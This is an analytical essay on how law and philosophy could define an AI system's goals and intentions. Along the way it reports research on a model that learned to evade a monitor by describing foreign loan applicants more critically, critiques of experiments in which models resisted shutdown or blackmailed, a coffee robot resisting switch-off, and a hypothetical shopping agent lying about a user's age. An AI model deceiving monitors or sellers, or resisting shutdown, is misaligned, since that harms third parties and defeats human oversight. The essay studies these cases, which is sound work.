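Several theories require more than a representation that affects behaviour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief. On his view, a system that acts and reasons as if it believed something, but experiences nothing, is a borderline case of a believer. On the stricter *hedonic theory* of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a machine that feels no pleasure has no desires.

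Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories don't make this connection, and they support the majority view with two examples. A person might act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. And if aliens visited the earth, we could plausibly tell that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. Regulators are in a similar position to us in the alien example, since they have to decide what to do about a system without knowing whether it has experiences.

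*Psychofunctionalism* defines belief and desire by the roles they play in a scientific theory of the human mind, so a system must have an internal organisation like ours to have either. Language agents are built very differently from human brains, so they might have neither. Critics call the theory chauvinistic because it would also exclude intelligent creatures whose minds work differently. A further drawback for AI law is that a system could become exempt merely because its designers chose an unusual architecture.

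Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a further condition of their own, that a system has no beliefs or desires if the explanation of each thing it does includes someone else's thoughts about that very action. A marionette can move in ways as complex as a person's, but its puppeteer thinks about each movement. The condition also excludes a shopping program that a person operates remotely, click by click, but not the shopping agent, whose user asks for shoes and never thinks about the individual clicks. They accept that it excludes companies too, since when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers while thinking of this as Microsoft's act. Courts still hold companies responsible for what they knew and intended, so legal attribution evidently doesn't depend on meeting this condition.

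### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even extensive observation can't always reveal what a system will do, which makes the internal view more important. They assume that an AI system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will bring the most utility, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the setting where observers have watched it.

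Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Observers know that its goal is for patients to recover. In the original setting, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the original data equally well but disagree about the new patients:

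| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice. The data still set a limit on how much worse B could be than A in the AI's view. For this example, the lowest possible advantage of B is:

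P(L and recovery | B) + P(L and no recovery | A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Here L means that a patient in the original data already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. An observer could rule out A only if the result were above zero. A result above zero is more likely if many of the original patients resembled the new ones. This is a mathematical version of the advice to test a system in conditions like those where people will use it.

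However, the paper shows that observers can't rule out any choice if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed but nobody knows how. They also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI expects its decisions to be fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

So far, the observer has known the AI's goal. But the medical AI might have learned its own measure of health, which usually but not always agrees with the one its developers record. Bellot and colleagues show that if nothing is known about how the two measures are related, nothing can be concluded about the AI's choices in a new setting. If the measures are closely related, some conclusions are still possible. For example, if the AI's own measure is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure is good, the guaranteed lower limit for B falls from −0.4 to −0.64. A limit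 of −1 would mean that nothing can be learned from the data.

Testing is still useful despite these theorems, because observations from several settings can narrow the possibilities. But the theorems do mean that a log of a shopping agent's purchases may not be enough to predict what the agent would do in a shop that tries to block it. An investigator would have to test the agent in such a shop or find out what its internal states represent.

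### Early attempts to detect goal-directedness

Neural networks have no labelled part that holds the goal. Researchers instead study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to recognise goal-directedness from these numbers. They first defined the goal-directedness of a policy π as a ratio:

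G(π) = P(π | reward) / P(π | random)

G is the probability of getting π by choosing a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting π by choosing a policy at random. A classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each method can estimate this ratio. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that π came from the first method, the estimate of G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

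In another version, Xu and Rivera compared ordinary reward functions with *sparse* ones, which reward only a few situations and so should favour policies that look further ahead. They tried a rough equivalent on Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, by training copies of it further on school maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every word or word fragment of the text, and others on only one or ten chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations. When tested on copies trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked them in the expected order, from the sparsest feedback to the densest.

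The classifier had detected something about how the models were trained, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no independent way to tell which models were goal-directed, and that the classifier might have picked up side effects of the training. In a test with a simple taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 moves in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but their classifiers still rated the policies about as goal-directed as before. Their definition doesn't refer to internal structure, so even a perfect classifier would have found traces of a certain kind of behaviour, not a target represented inside the model.

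### A model's map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for the target itself inside the model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, on square grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Some grids were open and others were full mazes. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

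Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. So the model was probably not following a habit such as "go right", which would explain the CoinRun program's behaviour.

The key had a clearer effect. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

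To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe took activations from just before the model began to reason, along with a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square contained the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11-by-11 grids it was right about 76% of the time. A simpler linear probe was right only 39% of the time, which suggests that the model doesn't store this information in a straightforward way.

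The probe correctly labelled 83 to 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, which blurred the recovered map. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

Other probes were designed to read the model's plans. The best probe identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the map became harder to read after the model reasoned, perhaps because reasoning replaces general information about the grid with information about the next move.

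The map can help distinguish a missing goal from a mistaken belief. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty picture of where things were. Chance must account for some of this agreement, because at least one of the four moves is right on any map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (87%) slightly better than they fitted the recovered map (82.5%), so the probe's map can't be quite the one the model uses.

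### Information that a system does not use

To meet the definition, a representation must help to cause the network's behaviour. Finding it with a probe is not enough, because a probe can also find information that has no influence on what the network does. Researchers can test for influence by changing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Arghal and colleagues did so with a method called *activation patching*. They took two grids that required different moves because the goal or the model's position differed. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers together did, if the researchers made the replacement where the model read the grid or immediately before it answered.

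This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because replacing everything the model has computed from one grid is much like showing it the other. The experiment doesn't isolate a state that represents the goal and show that the model's behaviour depends on it. Arghal and colleagues think the information is probably spread across layers, and they describe the causal link as an open problem. By List's test, the thermostat's dial qualifies as a goal more clearly than anything they found in GPT-OSS-20B, but only because the dial is much easier to adjust.

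### The experimenter's list of goals

A probe can detect only what its designers train it to detect. The grid probe had a label for the goal square because the researchers had decided in advance what the goal was. It had no label for keys, so it could not have revealed that a key was a second target. The probe shows that the model represents the location of the square identified as the goal in its instructions. This doesn't establish that reaching the square is the model's goal, because a model told to stay away from it would probably need to represent its location too.

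The same difficulty affects attempts to detect deception. A developer who wants a detector needs examples of honest and deceptive behaviour to test it on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that labelling these examples already requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They distinguish three levels of deception in animals and machines:

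- *Passive*: a stick insect looks like a twig and can't do otherwise.
- *Conditioned*: a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has led to playtime in the garden.
- *Tactical*: a poker player bluffs in order to make an opponent believe something false.

Only tactical deception has a false belief as its goal. An experimenter can test whether the dog is deceiving tactically, as the poker player does, by varying what the audience believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, its behaviour is probably conditioned. A tester could tell the shopping agent that the seller has already checked the user's passport. If the agent still enters a false age, it may only have learned to type whatever age a form seems to require.

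Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to conceal the role of nationality, or it might have acquired a reflex to criticise them. The rejected applicants would suffer the same discrimination in either case, but only a plan would make deceiving the monitor one of the model's goals.

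### Reading too much into language models

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In the 1970s, researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

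Summerfield and colleagues argue that many of the scheming experiments published by mid-2025 shared faults such as relying on striking anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In some, researchers told a model to pursue a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. The model sometimes kept working, and the researchers reported that it resisted being shut down. A suitable control would give the model an equally contradictory instruction about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If its responses varied just as much, the shutdown experiment would have shown only that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

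Summerfield and colleagues are also wary of words such as "know". Language models can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations with better than chance accuracy, and some researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues respond that a program's ability to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors. The objection also applies to probes, which can show that a network distinguishes two things but not how it uses the distinction.

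Their other main worry is role-play. A language model can play many characters, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless offstage. When a model blackmails a fictional employee in a story that leaves it no other way to complete its task, the result may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues think the danger is serious enough to need better evidence, and they don't claim that models lack harmful goals or could never scheme.

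Under a functional definition, a goal that comes from a role or an instruction is still a goal as long as it guides the system's behaviour. Role-play affects how long the goal lasts and how widely it applies. If a shopping agent deceives a seller about one customer's age, a court needs to know which goal guided that purchase. The seller's loss is the same whether or not the agent was playing a role. A regulator deciding whether the agent may be sold needs to know which goals persist when the user, the instructions and the story change.

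## What intention and self-awareness add to a goal

Scherer treated a goal as an intention, and he thought that whether machines can have intent was a metaphysical question. In both claims, he conflates having a goal, intending an outcome, and being aware of that intention. Philosophers usually distinguish the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action separates goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, from intentional action, and both from the acts of self-conscious human beings.

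### Intention as commitment to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what intention adds to a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains his view that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because a desire does not commit anyone to act. An intention controls what the person does when the time comes. Until then, the person tends to keep the intention without reconsidering it and to plan other actions around it. Someone who intends to catch a train on Friday buys a ticket, turns down an invitation for that evening, and doesn't decide again every morning whether to go.

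Bratman also thinks intentions have to meet standards that desires don't. They should be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs. Someone who intends an end, and believes a certain means is necessary for it, should intend the means too.

Under these standards, a goal need not be an intention. Suppose a student enters two competitions whose rules forbid one person from winning both. She does her best to win each one, so winning each one is her goal. But if she intended to win each one, her intentions would conflict with what she knows about the rules. Bratman would say she intends only to *try* for each prize. Her desire to win guides her work without committing her to winning.

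The philosopher Hugh McCann objects that this account introduces extra states that resemble intention. One alternative is to count any desire that guides behaviour as an intention, and to allow exceptions to the rule against inconsistent intentions. That would preserve Scherer's claim that a goal is an intention, but it would weaken his claim about metaphysics, because whether a machine has desires in the functional sense is largely an empirical question.

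An intention can also exist before any observable behaviour. A person may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and an observer looking for steady pursuit of a goal would not yet see any.

The stamping machine and the thermostat make no plans, so neither has intentions in Bratman's sense. A simple chess program has a goal but no commitment to a plan, because it searches again after every move and drops its earlier line of play as soon as another scores higher. A shopping agent might meet Bratman's conditions. Suppose a user asks it to buy running shoes when a sale starts on Friday, then on Wednesday asks for a kettle that would use up the budget. An agent committed to the first plan would keep enough money for the shoes or point out the conflict. It would also drop the plan if the user bought the shoes in person. Testers can check for these behaviors without knowing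 whether the agent is conscious.

### Knowing what one is doing

The link between intention and self-awareness comes mainly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (second edition, 1963), she introduced the term "non-observational knowledge" for the knowledge people have of some of their own movements. She held that people who do something intentionally know they are doing it without watching themselves. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, repeats Anscombe's example of sawing a plank. It seems incoherent to say that someone is sawing a plank intentionally but is unaware of it.

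Anscombe added that the same action has many descriptions, and that a person may know it under some but not others. Someone may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to his neighbour. He then saws the plank intentionally, but he doesn't intentionally damage his neighbour's property.

*Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) describes Anscombe's comparison of two shopping lists. A shopper carries one, and a detective who follows the shopper writes the other. When the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket but the detective changes the list. An intention is like the shopper's list because it sets a standard for what the person does.

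A shopping agent has something like both lists. It works to make the order match the user's request, and it updates its log to match what has happened. But a thermostat also has both, in its dial and its sensor, so having the shopper's kind of list isn't enough for self-awareness. Anscombe requires the agent to know what it is doing, and in a different way from the detective. If a shopping agent can report what it is doing only by reading its log, its knowledge is like the detective's. An agent that could answer correctly from its plan, before anything appeared in the log, would come closer to meeting Anscombe's requirement. But its answer might not be reliable, since language models often fail to mention, in their written reasoning, a hint that changed their answer.

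Donald Davidson, another philosopher, thought that a person could act intentionally without this knowledge. His example is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding and isn't confident that he is. But if he is making ten copies, Davidson says, he is doing so intentionally.

Anscombe's defenders have several replies. Stathopoulos classes making ten copies as an achievement, like winning a race, because a person can be doing it only if they will later have done it. Perhaps people never perform achievements intentionally, and only intentionally do other things that may lead to them. For instance, nobody would say that a person intentionally picks the winning lottery number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, that the man does know he is in the process of making ten copies, even if he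 doubts he will succeed. A more modest reply is that forming an intention only makes people more confident than they would otherwise be.

Even Davidson accepted that people know what they are doing intentionally under *some* description. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing. The dispute is therefore about how much people must know about their own actions, since both views hold that someone who acts intentionally is aware of doing something. This gives Scherer a good reason to mention intent and self-awareness together, but it doesn't show that a goal requires either, because a spider can pursue a goal without knowing what it is doing.

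### The grades of legal intent

Criminal law recognises several states of mind, and only some of them resemble intention as philosophers discuss it. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, defines four. The table applies them to someone who orders a restricted product online for a friend who is too young to buy it.

| Grade | What the Code requires for a result | Example |
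|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's "conscious object" to cause the result | Enters a false age so that the seller will believe it |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Enters a false age just to complete the form, knowing that it will mislead the seller |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | Suspects that the friend has lied about his age but enters it anyway |
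| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Never wonders about the friend's age, although the risk of misleading the seller is obvious |

For recklessness and negligence, the person must also fall far below the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means the same as "purposely", so many harms that people foresee are not intentional under the Code. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. The advocate would prefer not to hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him, and so kills him knowingly but not purposely.

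Some states have written the words "conscious object" into law, including New Jersey in its Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022). These words are an obstacle to finding purpose in a machine. Knowledge and recklessness also refer to what a person is aware of or consciously disregards. Only negligence depends on what a person *should* have been aware of. But the awareness in these definitions concerns facts and risks in the world, and does not obviously include awareness of oneself. Where relevant, the *Model Penal Code* also counts a corporation as a person, although a corporation has no consciousness apart from the people in it.

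Two other rules in the Code would be easier to apply to software. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. A conditional purpose also counts as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A shopping agent that gives a false age only when a shop asks would have a conditional purpose, if it could have a purpose at all.

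English criminal law has no general statutory definition of intention, and judges usually leave its meaning to the jury's good sense. But when a defendant causes a death while aiming at something else, the jury may find intention under the murder case R v Woollin only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. An English jury could therefore find that the man who blew up an aeroplane for the insurance intended to kill the passengers. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he killed them knowingly. English courts also treat a defendant as intending the means necessary to achieve his aim. In a case reported in 1960, a man offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt the mayor.

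### A calculation that separates aims from side effects

Computer scientists have defined the difference between an aim and a side effect mathematically. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition on a system's utility function and the probabilities the system assigns to the effects of its actions. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

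Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express the idea as a guarantee. In the simplest version, a system intends outcome O with action a if some other action a′ would be at least as good once O was certain to happen anyway:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed)

EU is expected utility, and "with O fixed" means that O turns out as it would have done after a.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 100, the garage at 60, and Alice's car at only 5. Setting the fire gives him 100 − 60 − 5 = 35, and doing nothing gives him 0.

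| What will happen anyway | Utility of setting the fire | Utility of doing nothing | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 35 | 0 | Set the fire |
| The insurer pays Bob | 35 | 100 | Do nothing |
| Alice loses her car | 35 | −5 | Set the fire |

If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would not set fire to the garage, so he intends to get the money. If something else were sure to destroy Alice's car, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he destroys it knowingly.

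Under this calculation, an agent also intends the means to its goal. If lightning were about to start the same fire, Bob would get the same 35 by doing nothing. So he intends the garage to burn, even though he loses by it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before it has finished. The robot intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

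A shopping agent that gives a false age also intends to deceive the seller. Suppose a completed order is worth 10 to the agent and anything else is worth 0. If the seller were going to believe that the user was an adult whatever the agent wrote, giving the true age would also lead to an order worth 10. The false age would then be no better than the true one, so the agent intends the seller to have the false belief. Suppose the agent also buys the last pair of shoes, so another customer misses out. If that customer were going to miss out anyway, giving the true age would still lose the sale, so the customer's disappointment is a side effect. Under the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the deception was also a means, but only outcomes that a system values for their own sake were goals. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers both means and ends, which makes it closer to the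 English rule on bribery.

### Several reasons for one act

The simple calculation fails when someone has several reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. Louis gets a utility of 50 from each death and would lose 200 if he went to jail. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of that, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. He would also plant it if Sibella were certain to die anyway. So when each death is considered separately, neither seems to be intended.

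Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test outcomes in groups. If both victims were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and Louis would stay at home. He intends every outcome in the smallest group that would change his choice if it were guaranteed. The group has to be as small as possible so that unwanted side effects aren't included and counted as intended.

The result depends on which alternatives the calculation considers. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay. The two sides in a lawsuit could similarly disagree about what a shopping agent should have done instead.

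The choice of variables matters even more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track, where it hits one man, whose body stops it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, but if a single variable covers both, that person intends his death.

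A company could use the same method to defend its shopping agent. It could propose a model with one variable for whether the order form accepts the age and another for what the seller believes. If acceptance alone leads to the sale in that model, the agent intends only to get the form accepted, and deceiving the seller is a side effect. Whether the model is right depends partly on how the shop works. If an employee reads each order before approving it, the sale depends on what that employee believes.

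### Results that are almost certain

Ward and colleagues compare their definition with seven requirements that the researcher Hal Ashton derived from criminal law. A system can intend only results it foresees, but those results need not be likely, and the system need not succeed. An assassin who takes a very difficult shot still intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that ordinary speech differs here, since people would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win the top prize, not that she intends to.

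Ashton also requires that a system can indirectly intend a side effect, as with the passengers on the aeroplane. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent, so their definition would not match the English rule on virtually certain results. A second test could cover indirect intent, which a system would have if it directly intended some outcome and considered the side effect almost certain to follow. An investigator would need less information about the system's utilities for this test, because they would not have to know exactly what the system was trying to achieve.

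The second test would need an exception for results that the system is trying to prevent. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If death were almost certain even with surgery, the test would imply that the robot indirectly intended the patient's death.

### What an investigator has to know

None of these calculations requires the system to be self-aware. They require only its utilities, its beliefs about the effects of its actions, and the alternatives open to it, though in practice an investigator rarely knows all three.

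Beliefs matter because a system can cause the result it wants without intending to. In a well-known example from philosophy, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle this way, because he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that, under their definition, a system intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the system's own model of the world. They show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lacks this property and can imply that a system intends something it can't influence. For example, if a video recommender benefits most when a user falls asleep with the app running, that definition might imply that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep, even if it can't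 affect whether that happens.

The chess program is the easiest of the four test machines to judge, because its scoring rule and its model of the game are written into its code. Whether the stamping machine intends to stamp depends on the model of the machine, as its MEG score did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that nobody intends an action that was the only one available, such as an epileptic seizure, so the machine can intend to stamp only if the model includes the option of not stamping.

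For systems with unknown utilities, Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition based on behaviour. The investigator guarantees an outcome regardless of what the system does, then checks whether the system changes its policy. In CoinRun, researchers put the coin directly in front of the program that had learned to run to the end of the level. The program kept running, so getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree if the system chooses the best policy in every situation and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

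They also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

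Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembled the man who ran over his uncle. Or the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish the first explanation, which concerns beliefs, from the second, which concerns utilities. Each demonstration was also a single conversation, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

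The behavioural definition also has trouble excluding thermostats. Read strictly, it ascribes no intent to a thermostat, because a thermostat never changes its policy. But for language models, Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of the output as a change of policy. By a similar standard, a thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it stays off when the sun does the heating. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems.

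### What a critic can still call missing

A follower of Bratman would say that these definitions omit commitment. Ward and colleagues reply that they define the intention behind a whole policy, which fixes what the system will do later. But a policy can fix a system's future behaviour without the system being committed to anything, just as a stamping machine will keep stamping tomorrow without any commitment to doing so. To find Bratman's kind of intention, a tester would also have to check whether the system keeps to its plans and makes them consistent with each other.

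The other omission is awareness. Scherer calls consciousness and self-awareness "metaphysical qualities", and he may well be right about consciousness. List argues that courts don't normally ask metaphysical questions about people. When judges decide whether someone acted freely, they ask about ordinary abilities, not whether the person could have broken the laws of nature. This is how they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. List would apply the same criteria to machines.

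The critic also has a good argument from sleepwalking. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen in his sleep and eats his flatmate's cake. If there had been cake beside his bed, he would not have gone to the kitchen, so by the behavioural test he intended to get cake. But under the *Model Penal Code*, movements during sleep are not voluntary acts, and every offence requires a voluntary act or an omission. The law therefore excuses someone whose behaviour could pass the test, apparently because he was not conscious.

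What this implies for machines depends on why consciousness matters. It may matter because a sleeping person can't take account of objections to what he is doing. A machine might be able to take account of objections without being conscious, and testers could check by telling a shopping agent that giving a false age is illegal and seeing whether it stops. But if the law requires conscious experience for its own sake, no calculation from utilities and beliefs can establish that a machine had a "conscious object".

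## Statutory definitions that cover too much or too little

The four kinds of definition largely agree about the chess program and the shopping agent, but not about the two simpler machines:

| A goal is ... | Stamping machine | Thermostat | Chess program | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a state the system steadily pursues, correcting its course | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it gets around obstacles |
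| what people designed or trained the system to do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its user, developer and training may give it different goals |
| what best predicts the system's behaviour | Depends on the observer's model | Borderline | Yes | Yes, though the choice of variables affects which goal |
| an internal state that represents a target | No | Yes for List, no under Fodor's conditions | Yes, if it scores positions | Yes, at least the written request |

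Kenton and colleagues' causal test is stricter than other definitions based on origin. Neither the stamping machine nor the thermostat passes it unless we count the people who made it as part of the system.

For a legislature, a definition that misses dangerous systems is worse than one that covers harmless ones. A legislature can exclude thermostats by adding conditions, but added conditions only narrow a definition, so they can't bring in a dangerous system that it misses. The feedback definition therefore errs more seriously by excluding face recognition than by including thermostats. For the same reason, it is a serious fault if the internal-state definition exempts neural networks.

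None of the four definitions separates the chess program from the shopping agent. A law meant to cover shopping agents but not chess programs therefore has to distinguish them by something other than their goals, which is roughly what legislators have done.

### From human-defined to implicit objectives

Weitzel traces the two main ways laws refer to objectives back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on common standards. In 2019, the OECD described an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress adopted almost the same words in a law that took effect in January 2021. Its definition, which appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* (2021), adds that AI systems perceive their environments, turn these perceptions into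 models, and use the models to work out options.

States have copied this wording. Counsel Stack's *§ 1700. Definitions* shows it in New York's General Business Law. In 2026, the Mississippi Legislature sent the governor *House Bill 1723*, whose main purpose was to define AI in these terms.

Like the definitions based on origin, "human-defined" depends on where an objective came from. Weitzel considers it a mistake. Regulators are most interested in rogue systems, which pursue objectives that nobody gave them. The definition would exclude these systems, so a system would legally stop being AI when people lost control of it.

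It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument. Congress defined AI as a system that *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives, and a system that begins to pursue something else would normally keep that ability. For example, a shopping agent that started ordering goods nobody wanted could still fill ordinary orders. Weitzel's objection is stronger for a system that has received its objectives only from another AI system.

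The OECD's explanation creates a different problem. The OECD says an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who began its development, although some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. If this makes every objective human-defined, the phrase doesn't exclude any system, even the stamping machine. If some objectives don't count as human-defined, the phrase may exclude the systems that most need regulating.

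In November 2023, OECD member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system that refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer requires humans to define them. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the changes were meant to bring definitions around the world closer together and reflect five years of technical progress. The EU and the Council of Europe adopted the new wording, but the US federal definition still has the old wording.

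The revised definition also added "content" to the list of outputs. O'Shaughnessy had pointed out in 2022 that a list of predictions, recommendations and decisions arguably leaves out systems that generate text or images. The US definition still lists only these three outputs. In ordinary speech a prediction is about the future, but researchers use the word for any estimate of unknown data. If courts use it as researchers do, the US definition probably covers language models, because they work by predicting the next piece of text.

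Weitzel prefers the definition used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes voluntary technical standards. NIST adapted the OECD's wording but refers only to "a given set of objectives". This wording covers rogue systems regardless of who defined their objectives or whether those objectives are implicit. But it leaves "objective" undefined, so Scherer's question remains unanswered.

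### Explicit objectives, implicit objectives and intended purpose

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system by seven elements:

1. It is machine-based.
2. Its design gives it some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
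7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Adaptation is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it. The European Commission explains the other elements in its guidelines, and its account of objectives combines several of the definitions that philosophers and computer scientists keep apart:

| Phrase | The Commission's explanation | Nearest definition of "goal" |
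|---|---|---|
| Explicit objectives | Clearly stated goals that the developer encodes in the system, such as maximising a reward | Origin |
| Implicit objectives | Unstated goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions | Prediction, or steady pursuit |
| Intended purpose | The use that the provider intends for the system | Intention, but a person's |

An explicit objective is close to what computer scientists call a training objective. In CoinRun, getting the coin was an explicit objective and reaching the end of the level was an implicit one. The Commission adds that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. It doesn't say which objective takes priority when the two kinds conflict, but this doesn't affect whether the Act applies, because either kind is enough.

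Weitzel thinks the new wording also leaves out rogue systems. He takes "implicit" to mean suggested or implied by an explicit objective, and compares it to the implied authority of a human agent, who may do what is necessary to carry out express instructions. An objective opposed to those instructions would then be neither explicit nor implicit. But on the Commission's reading, an objective counts if it can be deduced from behaviour, even if it conflicts with the developer's wishes. That reading covers rogue systems and better explains why the revision removed "human-defined". It isn't certain to prevail, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

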